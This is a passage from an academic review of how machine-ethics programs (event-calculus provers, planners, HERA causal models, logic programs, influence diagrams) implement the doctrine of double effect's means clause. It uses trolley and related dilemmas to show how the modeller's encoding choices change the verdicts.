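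Their definition formalises the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for deciding who caused an injury. A condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Sarmiento and colleagues illustrate it with two factories on a lake, each discharging enough waste to cut off a village's drinking water. If both discharge at once, both are causes under the NESS test, but neither is under the but-for test, since the other would have done the damage alone. If one factory's waste has already done the damage when the other's arrives, only the first is a cause under the NESS test.

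The NESS test handles such cases well, but its result depends on which events the modeller lists. Sarmiento and colleagues use a definition in which the direct cause of a fact is the last event that made it true. If the fact is that the trolley is no longer on section 2, the direct cause is the lethal crash in the bundled encoding and the harmless-looking collision in the split one. They describe their causal inquiry as factual and independent of policy choices, following Wright, who separated what caused an injury from who should be liable for it. That may be true of the test itself, but the modeller still chooses the events it is applied to.

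Sarmiento and colleagues recognise that an encoding can distort a moral verdict. They criticise programs that make someone's death a built-in effect of pulling the lever, because this makes pulling the lever look like shooting the person. In their view, the lever should affect only the trolley's movement, and the program should derive the death from that movement. They similarly advise that when someone turns on a light and faulty wiring starts a fire, the program should treat the fire as a separate automatic event that happens when someone presses the switch and the circuit is defective.

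This is sensible advice, and it supports the usual verdict on the switch case. But a modeller can't tell from it when to stop breaking events down. Someone who also applied it to the crash would make the man's death a separate event that follows from the collision, and the program would then allow the push under the 2015 rules.

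## Tests that remove the victim from the model

Berreby and colleagues' rules examine events one at a time, so they permit the push when the crash is split into two events. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for means is much harder to evade this way. Their program removes the victim from the model and checks whether the people on the track would still survive.

### Deleting a person

The program reasons from a set of axioms, which are formulae describing the tracks, the people, the trolley's movement and the agent's action. To find out whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, it takes three steps:

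1. List every name in the bad effect. "P3 is dead" contains only the name P3. Names inside other names count too, so "Jack is married to Mary's sister" contains Jack, Mary's sister and Mary.
2. Delete every axiom that contains any of those names.
3. Check whether the good effect still follows from the remaining axioms. If it does, the bad effect is only a side effect. Otherwise it is a means.

The good effect must also hold at a later time than the bad one. This condition rules out little in the trolley cases, because people who survive the trolley are still alive at every later moment.

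In ordinary logic, deleting premises never makes a new conclusion provable, but the test depends on new conclusions, such as that the trolley hits P1 once P3 is gone. The event calculus makes these provable because it assumes by default that nothing happens except what the axioms imply.

In the paper's notation, Γ is the set of axioms, f is the bad effect, g is the good effect and ⊙(f) is the set of names in f. The symbol ⊗ stands for what remains after the deletion:

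`⊗(Γ, θ) = {ψ ∈ Γ | ψ does not contain any term in θ}`

According to the paper's prose, f is a means to g if the truth of g changes when we remove the formulae that mention the entities in f. The printed condition does not match:

`Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t2)`

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". The minus sign subtracts the remaining axioms from the full set, which leaves only the formulae that mention the victim. In the footbridge case, this set would include the push but not the general axiom describing how the trolley moves along the track. The prover could not then show that the trolley would hit anyone else, so the push would pass the means clause. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that the push fails, so the subtraction is almost certainly a misprint. Without "Γ −", the condition agrees with both the prose and the results.

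### The two simulations

In both simulations, P1 is at position 4 of the main track and P2 is at position 5. The trolley starts on the main track at time 0 and advances one position per moment. In the switch case, the agent can send the trolley from position 3 to the start of a side track. P3 stands at position 3 of that side track. In the footbridge case, the agent can push P3 onto position 3 of the main track.

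Each death has a value of −1 and every other fact has a value of 0. An action must produce a net gain of more than 0.5. Preventing two deaths at the cost of one gives a gain of 1 for each moment counted, so both actions pass. (With only one person to save, the gain would be 0 and both would fail.)

| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
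| Simulating events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking the means clause | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result of the means clause | Passes | Fails |

Checking the act and intention clauses took another 0.57 seconds for the two cases together. Both actions pass these clauses, and the cases differ only in the means clause.

No fact in this encoding has a positive value, so the good effects are the deaths that do not happen. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that the definition has variants for facts that do not hold. Under the variant needed here, P3's death is a means to P1's survival if P1 dies once the program has deleted P3.

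In the switch case, the formula for the agent's action includes the trolley and the two tracks but not P3, so deleting P3 from the model leaves the formula unchanged. The trolley still leaves the main track and P1 and P2 still live, so P3's death is a side effect under this test.

In the footbridge case, the formula for the action includes the person pushed, P3, so deleting P3 also deletes the push. The trolley then continues to positions 4 and 5 and kills P1 and P2. P3's death therefore counts as a means, and the program forbids the push.

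### Why a split encoding does not help the pusher

The paper already has separate fluents for a person being dead and the trolley being on the rails. A modeller could split the footbridge case further by adding the fluents "P3 blocks the trolley" and "P3 has been struck", while still giving a negative value only to P3's death.

This split does not change the verdict. "P3 blocks the trolley" and "P3 is dead" refer to the same man, so testing the death also removes the blocking. The push still fails however finely the modeller divides the collision, as long as every part refers to P3.

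The test reaches this verdict without settling how close the death is to the blocking. It doesn't distinguish the two, because the operator must give the same answer for any two facts that contain the same names and hold at the same time. Suppose P3's hat blows off as he falls, and the modeller gives "P3 is hatless" a value of −0.01. The loss of the hat then counts as a means to saving P1 and P2, just as his death does. The operator detects that the plan needs P3, and it then treats every earlier harm to him as a means.

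This works well where the harm is grave. It also gives a sensible result if the man stops the trolley and walks away unhurt. The push then passes because there is no bad effect to test, whereas it would fail under Pereira and Saptawijaya's rule.

### Needing a person and involving one

A test for whether the plan needs the victim looks much like Quinn's idea of involving a person, and it sorts some difficult cases correctly. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated only the two basic dilemmas, but anyone can apply their definition to others by hand. In Mikhail's loop case, the man's body slows the train, so deleting him leaves the five to die and his death is a means. If a heavy object behind him slows the train instead, the object remains after he is deleted, so his death is a side effect. The test also separates the two versions of the trapped passenger by whether the car is heavy enough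 to stop the trolley without him.

Philosophers who defend the loop diversion would reject the operator's verdict on it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord discuss Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which allows such diversions. A program that dropped the means clause would allow the diversion, but it would also allow the push, which passes all the other clauses.

The operator disagrees with Quinn's account when the victim is an obstacle. Foot's potholers need to blast the fat man out of the cave mouth. Suppose the encoding contains the formula "the fat man blocks the exit". Deleting him removes the blockage, so the others walk out and his death counts as a side effect. The program would allow the dynamite, which Quinn's account forbids.

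The result changes if the modeller encodes the same cave differently, writing "the exit is blocked" as one fact that doesn't mention the man and adding an axiom that blasting him clears the exit. Deleting him then removes the blast but leaves the exit blocked, so the others drown. The program therefore counts his death as a means and forbids the dynamite.

Deleting an obstacle gives a more welcome result in self-defence. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes guns guarded by software that locks them when firing would be wrong. In one simulation, the software proves that it must not lock a gun, because the doctrine permits killing a gunman to save four police officers. The 2021 paper uses the same informal clauses as the 2017 paper and does not redefine the means operator. If the 2017 operator applies, the killing passes because deleting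 the gunman also deletes the threat. The officers survive in the reduced model, so his death is not a means to their survival. His guilt plays no part, so the same reasoning would excuse killing an innocent man stuck in a cave.

Under this test, an action can also count as impermissible because the agent depends on something the victim did long before. Suppose the switch is normally locked, and the man on the side track unlocked it that morning. Deleting him from the model also deletes the unlocking, so the bystander can't move the switch, the people on the main track die, and his death counts as a means. The program would classify turning the trolley as impermissible, although the bystander makes no use of his being on the track. Quinn's definition avoids this problem because unlocking the switch isn't what exposes him to harm.

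### When the plan helps the person it harms

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and give an example in which it becomes unintuitive. Someone hits a window with a bat and the window breaks. The program deletes the bat and the window because both are named in the hitting. Without the window, the breaking can't happen, so the hitting counts as a means to the breaking.

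That answer is right, but the same reasoning would apply to any earlier fact about the window. If the window was dusty, its dustiness would count as a means to its breaking, because deleting the window removes the breakage whether or not the dust contributed to it. Their main example, a stone thrown at a window, has the same defect. They explain it by imagining the stone removed, but the description of the throw also includes the window.

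The defect matters most in medicine, where the person harmed is usually also the person helped. Suppose a doctor injects Ann with a drug. The injection hurts her at time 1 (value −1) and cures her at time 2 (value +10). The pain contributes nothing to the cure. But deleting the axioms that name Ann removes the injection, the pain and the cure. If a fact with nothing left to support it counts as false, as in the window example, then Ann is no longer cured. The program then classifies her pain as a means to her cure and forbids the injection.

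A split encoding fixed Dennis and Fisher's smart home example, but it does not help here because the pain and the cure are already separate effects of the injection. The same reasoning would forbid most operations that leave a patient sore before she recovers.

A modeller can reverse the verdict by changing how the encoding records the benefit. Suppose it has no fluent for being cured, but has one for being ill, with a value of −10. The good effect is now that Ann is not ill at time 2. Deleting Ann also deletes the information that she was ever ill, so nothing in the reduced model implies that she is ill later. The good effect therefore remains, and her pain counts as a side effect. "Ann is cured" and "Ann is no longer ill" describe the same recovery, but the program permits the injection only under the second description.

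*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) restates a later version of the principle that makes an exception for self-sacrifice. It allows bad effects to serve as a means if the agent knows that they are confined to the agent itself. Someone who jumps in front of the trolley to save others would fail the original clause, since removing him from the model also removes the rescue, but he passes the revised one.

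The exception doesn't change the operator. It also depends on who is harmed, regardless of whether that person consented. It covers a doctor who gives herself a painful injection but not one who gives the same injection to a willing patient. McMahan's list of nullifiers handles this better because it includes the victim's consent.

### Giving the body its own name

The pusher fails the test because the death and the blocking name the same man. A modeller can change that by giving his body a name of its own. Suppose `b` stands for the body of P3, and the footbridge encoding contains these axioms:

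- The agent pushes `b` onto position 3 of the main track.
- Any heavy object in the trolley's path stops it.
- If the trolley hits `b`, then P3 dies.

The bad effect is still that P3 is dead, and its only name is still P3. The program deletes the axiom about his dying and keeps the other two. In the reduced model the agent pushes `b`, the trolley stops against it, and P1 and P2 live. P3's death is now a side effect. The other clauses give the same results as before, so the program allows the push. (This is again a derivation by hand, not a published simulation.)

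The published vocabulary lets the agent push only other agents, so the modeller would have to extend the push action to other moveable objects. This change is harmless, and anyone who wanted to put a rock on the bridge would make it.

If the modeller wrote `body(P3)` instead of `b`, the push would still fail, because the longer name contains P3. The verdict therefore depends on whether the body's name includes the man's. The same choice arises in modelling organ transplants. Since the organs go to different patients, a modeller would naturally give each one a short name, such as `k1` for a kidney. But if the formulae for removing and transplanting `k1` don't name the donor, the transplant still works when he is deleted from the model, and killing him for his kidney can look like a side effect.

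Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's main definition assumes that every object has at most one name. When objects can have several names, they use another definition, which also deletes formulae containing any term that the axioms prove equal to a name in the bad effect. If the victim is called both Cicero and Tully, and the axioms include "Cicero is Tully", this definition deletes formulae containing either name.

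That protects P3 only if the axioms prove that he is identical to his body. Philosophers disagree about whether people are identical to their bodies, and one reason to deny it is that a body usually still exists after the person has died. A modeller who keeps the one-name assumption and gives the man and his body different names has already denied that they are identical.

The modeller could instead require the program to delete a person's body and organs whenever it deletes the person. But if the man on the bridge is light and his heavy rucksack stops the trolley, the modeller has to decide whether the program should delete the rucksack too. The same decision arises for his wheelchair or the car he is sitting in. The modeller therefore faces a version of Foot's question, now about which objects are too close to a person to remain when the program deletes him.

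The choice of names can also change the verdict in the switch case. If the modeller calls the side track `trackOf(P3)`, the formula for sending the trolley there contains P3. Deleting P3 then also deletes the diversion, so P1 and P2 die and the program forbids the bystander to turn the trolley.

Even when the names stay the same, how facts are grouped into formulae can change the result. A modeller might write "the switch connects the two tracks" and "P3 is on the side track" as two axioms or join them with "and" in one. The two versions are logically equivalent, but deleting P3 leaves the switch working only if the axioms are separate. If they are joined, deleting P3 also removes the connection between the tracks, so the trolley stays on the main track and P3's death counts as a means.

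A program can also remove formulae to avoid a contradiction, whether or not they name anyone in particular. In *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2018) define statements of the form "if X were true, Y would be true". Such a statement is provable if some selection of the axioms is consistent with X and, together with X, proves Y. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use this definition for a further clause, that the agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the action, and do not change the means operator.

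If the program dropped axioms this way when testing means, it would clear the doctor. To test the case where Ann feels no pain, it could drop the axiom that the injection hurts and keep the one that the drug cures her. But it would also clear the pusher in a split encoding. To test the case where P3 does not die, it could drop the axiom that the collision kills him and keep his body on the track, where it would still stop the trolley.

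## Tests that remove the harm from a plan or causal model

Deleting a victim from the model also deletes everything that depends on the victim, which is why Ann's pain counted as a means to her own cure. A narrower test keeps the victim in the model and makes only the harm false. If the good effect still comes about, the harm was a side effect; otherwise, it was a means. Ann's doctor passes this test because Ann would still be cured without the pain.

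Some planning programs use a version of this test, as do programs based on causal equations. In both, the verdict depends on what else changes when the test removes the harm.

### Deleting an effect from a plan

Lindner and colleagues describe their planner's world with variables, each of which has one value at a time. A fact is a variable with a particular value, such as `man = onBridge`. The agent's actions change facts. So do exogenous actions, which happen automatically at set times if their conditions hold. A plan lists only the agent's own actions.

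A fact counts as a means to a goal if two conditions hold:

1. The goal is true at the end of the plan.
2. There is some set of actions in the plan such that, if we delete the fact from their effects and run the plan again, the goal is false at the end.

If a deletion makes a later action impossible, the program skips that action and carries on. The means clause rejects a plan if a fact with a negative value is true at the end and is a means to a goal.

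The second condition mentions a set of actions because a plan can produce the same fact more than once. Suppose the agent switches on a lamp and lights a candle, and either would make an object visible. Deleting the light from one action leaves the object visible, so the program has to delete it from both. Deleting every occurrence isn't always right either. If the agent presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the lamp as it was, while removing one changes it. The program therefore has to consider every combination, which makes checking a plan against double effect co-NP-complete: one well-chosen set of deletions can prove that a harm is a means, but nobody knows an efficient general way to show that no such set exists. (A journal version, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, followed in 2020.)

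The published footbridge encoding has two variables, `man` for the man on the bridge and `men` for the five on the track:

`push: requires man = onBridge; makes man = deadOnTrack`

`advance (at time 1): if man = onBridge, makes men = dead`

To test whether the man's death is a means, the program deletes `man = deadOnTrack` from the push. The push then does nothing, so the man is still on the bridge at time 1 and the trolley kills the five. His death therefore counts as a means, and the program forbids the push.

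But deleting the man's death also takes him off the track, because a single variable records both where he is and whether he is alive. In effect, the program has compared pushing him with not pushing him. The pusher's excuse concerns a possibility that the variable has no value for, in which the man lands on the track, stops the trolley and lives.

### Separating the man's place from his life

A modeller can supply the missing possibility by using one variable for the man's place and another for his life:

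`push: requires place = onBridge; makes place = onTrack and life = dead`

`advance (at time 1): if place = onBridge, makes men = dead`

In this new encoding, worked through by hand using the published definitions, being dead still has a value of −1 and being on the track has a value of 0. When the program deletes `life = dead` from the push, the man still lands on the track. He is no longer on the bridge at time 1, so the five live, and his death is now a side effect.

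The goal is unchanged and the final values add up to +4, so only the push's own value of −1 still rules it out.

Even when the split leaves the verdict unchanged, it changes the reasons the program can give for it. Lindner and colleagues point out that the published encoding gives two reasons against the push, that pushing is bad and that the man's death is a means. The split encoding gives only the first, which the modeller entered by hand.

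*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes a follow-up system that produces such explanations. When a user suggests an alternative to the planner's plan, the system forces the planner to include it, tests both plans under a chosen moral principle, and explains the difference. In the paper's version of the care-robot case, a user asks about begging the old man, Frank, instead of lying to him. The system's explanation is that the original plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, whereas begging him is not. This is clear, but it only repeats the values that someone gave to lying and begging. An explanation of why the push was wrong in the split encoding would be of the same kind.

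A modeller could instead give a negative value to the man's being in the trolley's path, as on Wedgwood's and Mikhail's accounts. Deleting that fact leaves him on the bridge, and the five die, so the means clause forbids the push. The bystander at the switch still passes, because the trolley would leave the main track even if nobody stood on the side track.

### Harms that come after the agent has acted

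In both footbridge encodings, the push itself kills the man before the trolley reaches him. Sarmiento and colleagues advise against this kind of shortcut, and removing it would lift the published ban on the push, even with a single variable for the man. Suppose the push makes `man = aliveOnTrack`, and the trolley's arrival changes this to `deadOnTrack`. If the test removes the second change, the man is alive on the track and the five are still safe, so his death counts as a side effect.

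Under a literal reading of the definition, a harm can also never be a means if an exogenous action produces it, because the test deletes effects from actions in the plan, and a plan contains only the agent's actions. In the published switch encoding, for example, pulling the lever moves only the lever, and the trolley's automatic advance kills the man on the side track. No action in the plan has his death as an effect, so the bystander would pass the test however useful his death was to her.

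That verdict happens to be right, since deleting the death from the trolley's advance would not harm the five. But a case like the experimental treatments one shows what can go wrong. A doctor injects a patient with poison so that surgeons can transplant his organs into five others. The surgeons operate automatically once he is dead. The injection has a value of 0, the death −1 and the five cures +5.

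- Fast poison: the injection makes the patient dead. Deleting this effect prevents the transplants, so his death is a means and the program forbids the injection.
- Slow poison: the injection puts poison in the patient's blood, and an exogenous action makes him dead an hour later. The plan contains no action that makes him dead, so his death is not a means and the program permits the injection.

Lindner and colleagues probably did not intend this. Their 2018 workshop version includes a preliminary definition that covers effects of "an endogenous or exogenous action", where endogenous actions are the agent's own. The formal definition, in both that version and the later one, mentions only actions in the plan. Extending it to exogenous actions would catch the slow poisoner and leave the published trolley verdicts unchanged. It would not catch the pusher in a split encoding, because his plan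 works without the death, regardless of who or what causes it.

The means clause also applies only to harms that are still present at the end. Suppose an agent knocks out a guard, takes his keys and frees five hostages, and the guard then wakes up unhurt. Because he is conscious at the end, the program does not check whether the plan used his unconsciousness. When discussing a different principle, Lindner and colleagues suggest recording temporary harms with special facts that stay true forever. A modeller could add the fact "the guard has been harmed" and give it a negative value, but this creates another split encoding. Deleting that fact still leaves the guard unconscious long enough to lose his keys, so the test does not count the recorded harm as a means.

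The planner's proportionality check has the opposite fault. It adds up the values of all the facts at the end, including harms that have nothing to do with the agent. Sarmiento and colleagues object in general to attributing every change in the world to the agent, and imagine a hitman who shoots one of the people in the trolley problem before the trolley turns. If a model of the switch case also included six people whom a hitman kills elsewhere, the total after pulling the lever would be 5 − 1 − 6 = −2, so the program would forbid saving the five.

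### Looking for the harm among an action's preconditions

In their 2017 paper, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketched a simpler test for planners that use STRIPS, a classic planning format in which each action has preconditions and adds or deletes facts. They count an effect e1 as a means to an effect e2 if e1 is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action adds e2. A program can check this without removing anything or running the plan again.

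Lindner and colleagues answered with the example of a robot that serves tea. The robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some. It then serves Bob and finally Alice, and it can serve each of them only if that person wants tea. By the STRIPS test, Bob's wish for tea is a means to Alice's having tea, because his wish is a precondition of serving him and a later action gives Alice her tea. If the robot served Alice first, her wish would instead be a means to Bob's having tea.

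As worded, the test also misses that Bob's wish is a means to his having tea. The test depends on one action coming before another, but here the same action requires the wish and supplies the tea. Deleting effects gives the right answer for both Bob's tea and Alice's. If the announcement did not make Bob want tea, the program would skip serving him, and Alice would still get hers.

The STRIPS test would also permit the push in the planner's encoding, even though that encoding combines the man's location with his death. The plan's only action requires the man to be on the bridge, so no action requires him to be dead. To get the usual verdict against the push, a modeller would have to add at least two more steps. For example, the trolley could stop, which would require the man to be dead on the track, and then the five could walk free. If stopping the trolley required only that he be on the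 track, the test would again permit the push. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord present the test as preliminary work, and it is clearly weaker than their main one.

### HERA's causal equations

Martin Mose Bentzen applied double effect to causal models in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016), building on Judea Pearl's work on causation and John Horty's logic of agency. In this approach, an action is permissible if a certain logical formula is true in a model of the situation. In *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (2016), Bentzen argues that formal tools are useful partly because they force people to make their conceptual choices explicit. Bentzen also thinks that most civilian robots should avoid making anyone worse off, while robots in disasters or war may need double effect.

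Bentzen, Lindner and Nebel then built the approach into HERA, the software library for robots. A HERA model has a true-or-false variable for each action and consequence, and an equation for each consequence. In the switch case, one equation sets the variable for the death of the man on the side track to true if the agent throws the switch, and another sets the variable for the deaths of the five to true if the agent does not.

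Lindner and colleagues test for means with a but-for definition. In the model M, when the agent chooses option w, y is a but-for cause of φ if:

`M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ   and   M{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬φ`

We call y a but-for cause of φ if both are true and φ becomes false when we force y to be false and leave every other equation alone. The means clause forbids an action if one of its bad consequences is a but-for cause of a good one.

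The table shows this test applied to HERA's three published dilemmas and to two new encodings of the footbridge dilemma, which HERA's designers did not model. The sign `:=` means "is true exactly when".

| Case | Equations | If the harm is false | Means clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | one dies := throw switch; five die := not throw switch | The five still live | Passes |
| Overloaded boat | boat sinks := not throw man; big man dies := throw man or boat sinks; three die := boat sinks | The three still live | Passes |
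| Motivating lie | false belief := lie; motivated := false belief; exercises := motivated; healthy := exercises | Mr Smith is not healthy | Fails |
| Footbridge, bundled | man fatally blocks trolley := push; five die := not (man fatally blocks trolley) | The five die | Fails |
| Footbridge, split | man blocks trolley := push; man dies := man blocks trolley; five die := not (man blocks trolley) | The five still live | Passes |

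All five actions pass the other clauses if the acts themselves have a value of 0. HERA therefore permits a crew to throw a man into the sea but forbids a robot to tell an old man a lie that gets him to exercise. Many people would find these verdicts hard to accept together. They result from how the equations connect each harm to the benefit, and the means clause does not depend on the size of the harm.

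### The man in the boat

Lindner and colleagues recognise that permitting the throw seems to breach the means clause. They explain that the throw is not a but-for cause of the big man's death, because without it the boat would sink and he would drown with the other three.

The big man's death is unavoidable in the model, but the throw would be permissible even if his death were avoidable. Suppose he is wearing the only life jacket and the crew would take it off him before throwing him out. He would then survive if the boat sank, so the equation for his death becomes `big man dies := throw man`, and the throw is a but-for cause of his death. If we make his death false, the crew have still thrown him out, the boat still floats and the three still live, so his death is a side effect. The total value is 3 − 1 = 2, and HERA still permits the throw.

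The three are saved because the man's weight leaves the boat. The published model represents this separately from his death, so it is a split encoding. Under this encoding, the crew has the same excuse as the pusher on the footbridge, since both plans require moving a heavy person but don't require that person to die.

The life jacket does change the result under another of HERA's principles, the Pareto principle, which rejects an option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. In the published model, nobody gains if the crew do nothing, so the principle requires the throw. With the life jacket, the big man gains if they do nothing, so the principle allows either choice.

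Lindner and colleagues' explanation could also excuse too much, because it exempts a harm from the means clause if the harm would have happened anyway. In 1884, two shipwrecked English sailors killed a dying cabin boy, and the survivors ate him. Suppose a model records that the boy would have died anyway and that the crew can eat him only if they kill him and he is dead. The killing is not a but-for cause of his death, but his death is a but-for cause of their survival. The means clause forbids the killing if HERA tests every harm, but not if, as the explanation implies, it tests only harms that the action causes.

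The planner does not exempt harms that the agent cannot prevent. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel construct an abstract plan in which a harm will be present at the end whatever the agent does, but the plan reaches its goal only if the harm comes early. Their test counts the harm as a means. This seems better than exempting it, because people can make use of a death they could not have prevented.

A modeller could try to forbid the throw by using one variable for both the man's leaving the boat and his drowning. The boat would then stay afloat exactly when that variable was true, and setting it to false would sink the boat. But if the same variable also had to cover his drowning when the boat sinks, the sinking and his death would each depend on the other, and HERA does not allow equations to form a loop. To record that he dies either way, the modeller needs one variable for his leaving the boat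 and another for his death. A modeller could therefore end up with the split encoding just by trying to describe the case fully, without meaning to excuse the crew.

### A lie that works because someone believes it

The verdict on the lie looks more secure, since Mr Smith would not exercise if he did not believe the robot. But the harmful variable combines two things: Mr Smith believes the story, and the story is untrue. A modeller could separate them:

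- Mr Smith believes the story := lie
- his belief is false := he believes the story and the story is untrue
- he is motivated := he believes the story

The remaining equations stay the same, and only the falsity of his belief has a negative value. If we set the variable for falsity to false, Mr Smith still believes the story, exercises and becomes healthy. The falsity is therefore a side effect, and HERA permits the lie, provided the act of lying has no negative value of its own.

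Every liar could use this defence, because a lie usually works by being believed and would work just as well if it were true. The defence is no more convincing than the potholers', but the equations are accurate. They distinguish whether a claim is believed from whether it is false, and a claim can be either without being the other. This makes the distinction harder to dismiss than the contrived one between being dead and not being alive. A critic would have to say that deliberately giving someone a belief you know to be false is already wrong, whether or not its falsity is useful.

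### Different dilemmas with the same equations

The split encoding of the footbridge has a neutral variable for the man's blocking the trolley. That variable is true exactly when the agent pushes, so a modeller could leave it out and write:

`man dies := push`

`five die := not push`

Apart from the names, these equations and values are the same as the published ones for the switch. If the modeller writes the footbridge this way, no test that uses only the equations and values can distinguish it from the switch, whether the test uses but-for causes or anything more elaborate. HERA would have to permit both or forbid both, unless the modeller gave the push a negative value.

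In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (2017), Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues use such matches on purpose. They model a pregnancy in which treatment will save triplets but kill their mother, using equations with the same structure as those for the switch. They also match the overloaded boat with a hijacked plane that the military can shoot down before it crashes into a populated area. The passengers, like the big man, will die either way. They predicted that people would find the switch and the pregnancy harder than the boat and the plane, because the victims in the first pair would otherwise have lived. Participants' ratings supported this.

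The matching works well for that purpose but leaves out a difference that matters to double effect. The boat's crew need to move the big man, whereas the military do not need the passengers and would shoot down the plane just as readily if it were empty. Quinn's account would treat the throw as direct agency and the shooting as indirect. The two cases have the same equations because the equations represent who dies under each option but not what the agent needs from the victims. The pregnancy model similarly does not specify how the treatment kills the mother, so it does not show whether her death contributes to saving the triplets.

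The values assigned to effects can also change the verdict. HERA assigns +5 to the five not dying. Kuhnert and colleagues mention that 0 might also be appropriate, since surviving does not improve on already being alive, and say that the choice doesn't affect their findings. But it would affect the double-effect verdicts. With a value of 0, the bystander at the switch would intend nothing with a positive value and her action would have a total value of −1, so saving the five would be impermissible in HERA. Even the bundled push would satisfy the means clause, because there would be no good effect for the man's death to cause.

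The designers of HERA acknowledge that its models do not represent the people affected. In 2018, Lindner and Bentzen published a formal version of Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, and its models include the people whom actions affect. This might help with the footbridge, because a modeller could record that the man is affected when his body blocks the trolley, even if the variable for the blocking has no negative value. But the bystander who diverts the trolley also affects the man on the side track, so the program would have to check whether the effect on a person helps to achieve the goal. The result would again depend on which variables the modeller connects to that person.

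### When a program is unsure which model is right

HERA can also represent uncertainty by holding several models at once and giving each a probability. In its designers' example, a robot does not know whether baking cakes is good or whether killing people is good. It starts with four models, one for each combination of values, each with a probability of 0.25. It updates these probabilities when it sees people praise or condemn something. Under double effect, its confidence that killing is permissible starts at 0.5, stays there when someone praises a cake, and falls to 0.2 when someone condemns a death.

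Those four models differ only in their values, but the definition allows any collection of models. A modeller could therefore include both encodings of the footbridge, with a probability of 0.5 each. HERA's confidence that the push is permissible would then be 0.5, which at least reflects the uncertainty better than a yes or no.

The program would have difficulty learning which encoding to prefer. Both give a negative value to an outcome in which the man dies, so evidence that people condemn his death would change the probability of both encodings equally. Observing more trolleys would not help if every man they hit died, since both encodings predict the same events. If a man stopped a trolley and survived, that would show that a man can block a trolley without dying, which would favour the split encoding. The program would then assign a higher probability to its being permissible to push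 people who are very likely to die.

### Counterfactual logic programs

Pereira and Saptawijaya labelled killings as intentional by hand in an earlier program, but later used counterfactuals to test whether a harm is a means. Their paper *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* adapts Pearl's account to logic programs, in which the arrows in the rules represent the direction of causation. *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming* describes the same method and its use for moral judgment.

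The logic programs follow Pearl's three steps for answering a counterfactual question. First, they infer which background conditions would explain what happened, a form of reasoning called abduction. Then they hold those conditions fixed and use an updating mechanism to override the rule for the fact being changed. Finally, they derive what would follow.

This improves on the labels because the program now derives whether a harm contributed to the rescue. But someone still has to choose the fact to change. Suppose the rules for the footbridge are:

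`hit <- pushed`

`dead <- hit`

`saved <- hit`

If the program removes the trolley's collision with the man, the five die, so the collision counts as a means. If it removes only his death, the five still live, so his death counts as a side effect. Both results are correct, and the rules are the same, but a modeller who treats being hit as the harm will forbid the push, while one who counts only the death will permit it.

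## Tests that ask whether the agent would still have acted

A causal model can show whether saving the five required the man's death, but not whether the agent acted to bring it about. Some researchers compute the agent's intentions from her preferences and her beliefs about causes, instead of specifying them by hand. Roughly, an outcome was not part of her reason for acting if she would have done the same without it.

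### Removing outcomes from an influence diagram

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) represents a decision as an influence diagram, a graph with three kinds of node: decisions (such as throwing the switch), states of the world (such as the trolley hitting a man) and utilities (numbers for how much the agent values the results). A program solves the diagram by finding the policy, or set of choices, with the highest expected utility. Doing nothing is the default, and departing from it slightly reduces utility.

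To find what the agent intends, the program takes two steps:

1. It works out the best outcome that the agent can foresee from her policy.
2. It looks for a smallest set of nodes whose removal would change the best policy. She intends the nodes in that set, with the values she foresees for them.

In the switch case, the bystander would still throw the switch if the program removed the nodes for hitting and killing the man on the side track, so hitting and killing him are side effects. If the program removed the nodes for the five, she would not throw the switch, so she intends to save them.

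The definition applies to whole plans. Suppose one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can divert the trolley from the side track to an empty one. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, but an agent who plans to throw the second switch as well intends to save everyone.

In Mikhail's loop case, hitting a man stops the trolley before it reaches the five. The agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him, because she would make the same choice if he survived. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that an intention to harm could explain why people judge this diversion more harshly than the ordinary one. But under the definition, she intends only to hit him, so the explanation works only if hitting someone already counts as harm. That premise is part of Mikhail's theory of battery but not of the influence diagram.

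### Eleven versions of the switch case

An observer usually doesn't know what an agent wants. The program therefore starts with many possible agents, including some who value all lives equally, some who favour their relatives and some who want people dead. It keeps those who would have done what the observer saw, and calculates from these how likely it is that the agent intended harm.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on 100 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each read stories in which a man called Hank diverts a trolley. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, and at least one track always held a single person, which gave 11 combinations. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used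 a slider to show whether Hank seemed to value all lives equally or only loved ones.

Participants found the action more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer, and less permissible when it killed the brother. In every combination, they were more willing to say that Hank acted to save than that he acted to kill. The model predicted permissibility from the inferred intention to harm, weighted 0.8, and the net number of lives saved, weighted 0.2. Its predictions correlated with participants' answers at R = 0.97, or 0.95 in a version with only three adjustable parameters.

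The fit is close, but it is weak evidence about the closeness problem. All 11 stories used the layout of the switch case, where the death does not help the rescue. The experiment tested whether people infer an agent's desires from the lives at stake. It did not include a footbridge case, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the loop case only with earlier studies.

### Holding an outcome fixed

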